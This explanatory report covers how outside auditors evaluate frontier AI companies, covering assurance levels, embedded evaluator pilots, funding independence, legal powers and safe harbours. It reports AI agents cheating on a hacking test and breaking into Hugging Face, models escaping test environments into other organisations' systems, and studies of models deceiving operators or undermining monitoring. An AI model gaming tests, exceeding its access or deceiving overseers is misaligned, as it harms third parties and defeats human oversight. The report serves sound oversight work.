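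Confirmation can uncover errors. An assessor who repeats a test may find that small changes in wording alter the result, and one who reviews a set of hacking exercises may conclude that they measure skill at puzzles rather than hacking. But to repeat a test properly, the assessor needs nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring guide. The Forum admits that these are often hard to get.

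The company decides when to call in an assessor and how deeply the assessor may look. The Forum suggests that confirming selected results may be enough for a model far below a dangerous level of capability. However, the company usually relies on its own tests to determine how far below that level the model is. If those tests underestimate the model's capabilities, the company will ask for a light check when the model needs a thorough one.

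The usual contract also lets the company read the assessor's draft. According to the marketing firm Stan Ventures's summary of OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI pays assessors in money or subsidised computing regardless of their findings, and reviews drafts only to keep out proprietary or risky details.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors more control. Auditors would choose their own measures and could widen an audit if they found something unexpected. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A company could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions.

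AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels range from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

| Level | Access and scope | Resistance to deception | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, mainly about one system | Low, because the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides | Baseline for all frontier AI |
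| AAL-2 | More non-public information and a broader look at the company | The auditor relies less on the company's statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | All relevant systems, processes and risks | The auditor takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible, so fund research and pilots |
| AAL-4 | The same broad scope, with continuous checks | The auditor can rule out any deception that matters to the findings | Not yet feasible, so fund research and pilots |

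"Frontier" here means no more than a year behind the best existing systems. Suppose a company leaves a damaging test result out of the file it gives the auditor. At AAL-1, the auditor would probably never learn of it. At AAL-2, an interview with the engineer who ran the test might reveal it. At AAL-4, the auditor would need a way to confirm that nothing was missing from the file, such as a complete test record that the company couldn't edit.

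The Forum and Brundage and colleagues disagree most about scope and timing. The Forum's guidance covers tests of models and their safeguards but not compliance audits. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, safety decisions and the models that only its staff use. They also want findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, whereas the Forum leaves the timing of assessments to developers. Both groups have an interest in the outcome, because the Forum represents the companies that auditors would examine, and Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would do some of the auditing.

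Miles Brundage also co-founded AVERI, the institute that ran one of the double-blind tests of Gemini. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he explains that the institute mainly aims to make it practical for others to conduct audits, through pilots, standards and tools. One of its tools, BenchRisk, rates the quality of benchmarks, and an auditor could use it to vouch for a company's private tests without publishing them. AVERI's staff also helped write AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, though Brundage regards it as only a "bronze standard". He and his colleagues would like a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

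### Access after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in all.

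METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. To read them all in the six days, three people working eight hours a day would each have had to read nearly 500 an hour. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they acknowledged that the analysing agents had much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said that researchers lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents are doing when they work together.

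The investigation is better evidence of what the agents did than of what they didn't do, because a person can check a message that an AI analyst has flagged but can't easily tell what it missed. The investigators also had to rely on the records OpenAI had kept, as anyone investigating after an incident must.

METR proposes going further in such investigations by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying whether training encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR is also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

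### METR's access to Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators a place inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". At the end of the month, both companies signed a White House accord with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. The six companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the accord is voluntary. NPR found that evaluators still had no uniform rules to support them in negotiations.

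Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

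Anthropic offers two lower tiers of access as well. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the part of a risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons under these terms. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge. If an evaluator reports no problem, readers therefore need to know its tier to judge whether it found none or wasn't allowed to publish what it found.

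Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to see the evidence it can't safely publish and to publish their conclusions instead. This access raises security concerns. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on the company's own computers reduces this risk, but it also lets the company watch what they do.

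On October 20 and November 5, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The first appeared five days after Anthropic announced the new access, so it probably reveals little about what that access adds.

### OpenAI's pilots

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, sets out protocols, including ones for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI said the work supported its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

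| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Main limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | OpenAI selects the models and tests, and decides on requests for more |
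| Main limits on publication | Narrow redactions | Redactions, and a restriction on what employees say | Redactions, and nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed.

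According to the blogger thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish two reports. It can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and the logs are missing, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused and how this limits Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer said. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

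Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain limits on access essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* commits to reporting which access requests OpenAI declined. Such disclosures let readers tell whether evaluators found nothing or were unable to look, but they don't supply the missing evidence. If Transluce finds that a model used only inside OpenAI deceives its operators, it can tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public.

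Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". Critics agree that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having any substantial conversation with them. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that the industry has no standards for this work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

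Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three of them for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the dispute may make employees whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved less willing to bring Apollo bad news, because Apollo has to inform OpenAI before discussing it with them in any depth.

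In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee ran the test and found several new vulnerabilities, as METR had at Anthropic in March. The assessments by Apollo and Transluce had just begun or had not yet started when OpenAI announced them, so nobody yet knows how strictly OpenAI will apply its restrictions.

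### Paying for independence

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. According to its *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026. Transluce also takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides equipment and office space.

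AVERI's donors include current and former employees of leading AI companies, though no executives, and no donor provides a majority of its funding. Several AI companies have offered it API credits. These ties are weaker than a fee but still worth disclosing.

Anthropic pays Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already had a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture clearly doesn't meet. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also unusual, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi, citing The Information, writes that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

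Refusing payment doesn't make an auditor fully independent, because a company might not invite it back after a critical report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a small, badly framed staff survey. Anthropic later gave METR more access, which suggests that criticism doesn't always lead a company to shut an auditor out. However, the review didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model.

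METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Working with four companies makes an auditor less dependent on any one of them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between auditing and industry, and that the field urgently look for ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the company under audit. For example, companies could pay into a common fund that an independent body uses to appoint auditors, so companies would no longer choose their own.

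### What the law can compel

From January 1, 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. Developers will presumably choose and pay their auditors, so much of the conflict of interest will remain. The audits may also miss harms that the rules don't mention.

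The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission investigate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand documents from a model's provider. If those aren't enough to judge whether the provider has complied, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It can fine a provider that refuses.

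These powers come closest to removing the owner's veto, but they belong to the Commission, so a charity or university can't use them to demand its own access.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a right to data, but only from very large online platforms and search engines. A national regulator vets the researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and make their results public free of charge. They can use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU and what platforms do about them. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. Article 40 would help with auditing an AI model such as a chatbot only if the model were part of a covered platform or search engine, however many people used it.

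Investigations and lawsuits can also force companies to hand over evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into AI companies, and California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents involving a "loss of control". Legal proceedings may reveal documents that companies would not voluntarily give evaluators, but they usually start after something has gone wrong and can take years.

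### Protection for uninvited auditors

Uninvited auditors need protection from the company whose product they test. Facebook closed the accounts of the researchers behind Ad Observer, and other researchers have worried about prosecution under US anti-hacking law. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a company not to sue over good-faith safety research that followed its rules for reporting faults. A technical safe harbour would protect the researchers' accounts from suspension. The second promise matters because a safety test can look just like misuse, as when an auditor asks a chatbot about poison to check whether it refuses to help with poisoning.

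Longpre and colleagues propose protecting only people who follow agreed rules, and letting independent reviewers, such as universities, help decide who qualifies. This is their answer to owners who object that criminals would claim to be researchers. A company could still ban someone who used a dangerous answer or published other people's private data. Independent review also keeps the company from protecting only the researchers it likes.

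Brundage and colleagues also support a safe harbour, provided that auditors follow established good practice and someone remains liable for any harm. They address the recommendation to policymakers as well as companies, which is sensible because a company's promise not to sue doesn't prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges.

Owners also want time to fix a fault before an auditor publishes it. OpenAI included this in the principles for outside assessors that it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense if the auditor has found a way around a model's safeguards, since publishing it immediately would help attackers. But an owner with no deadline could postpone the repair and the publication indefinitely. Computer security researchers often give the company a deadline, commonly 90 days, and then publish whether or not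 it has fixed the fault.

How long an auditor should wait before publishing depends on the fault. Nobody can exploit the welfare chatbot's wrong appeal deadline, and claimants who hear about it can check the date elsewhere, so the charity should publish at once. A safe harbour would protect the charity's test accounts while it gathered the evidence, but would give it no right to see the chatbot's logs or hidden instructions.
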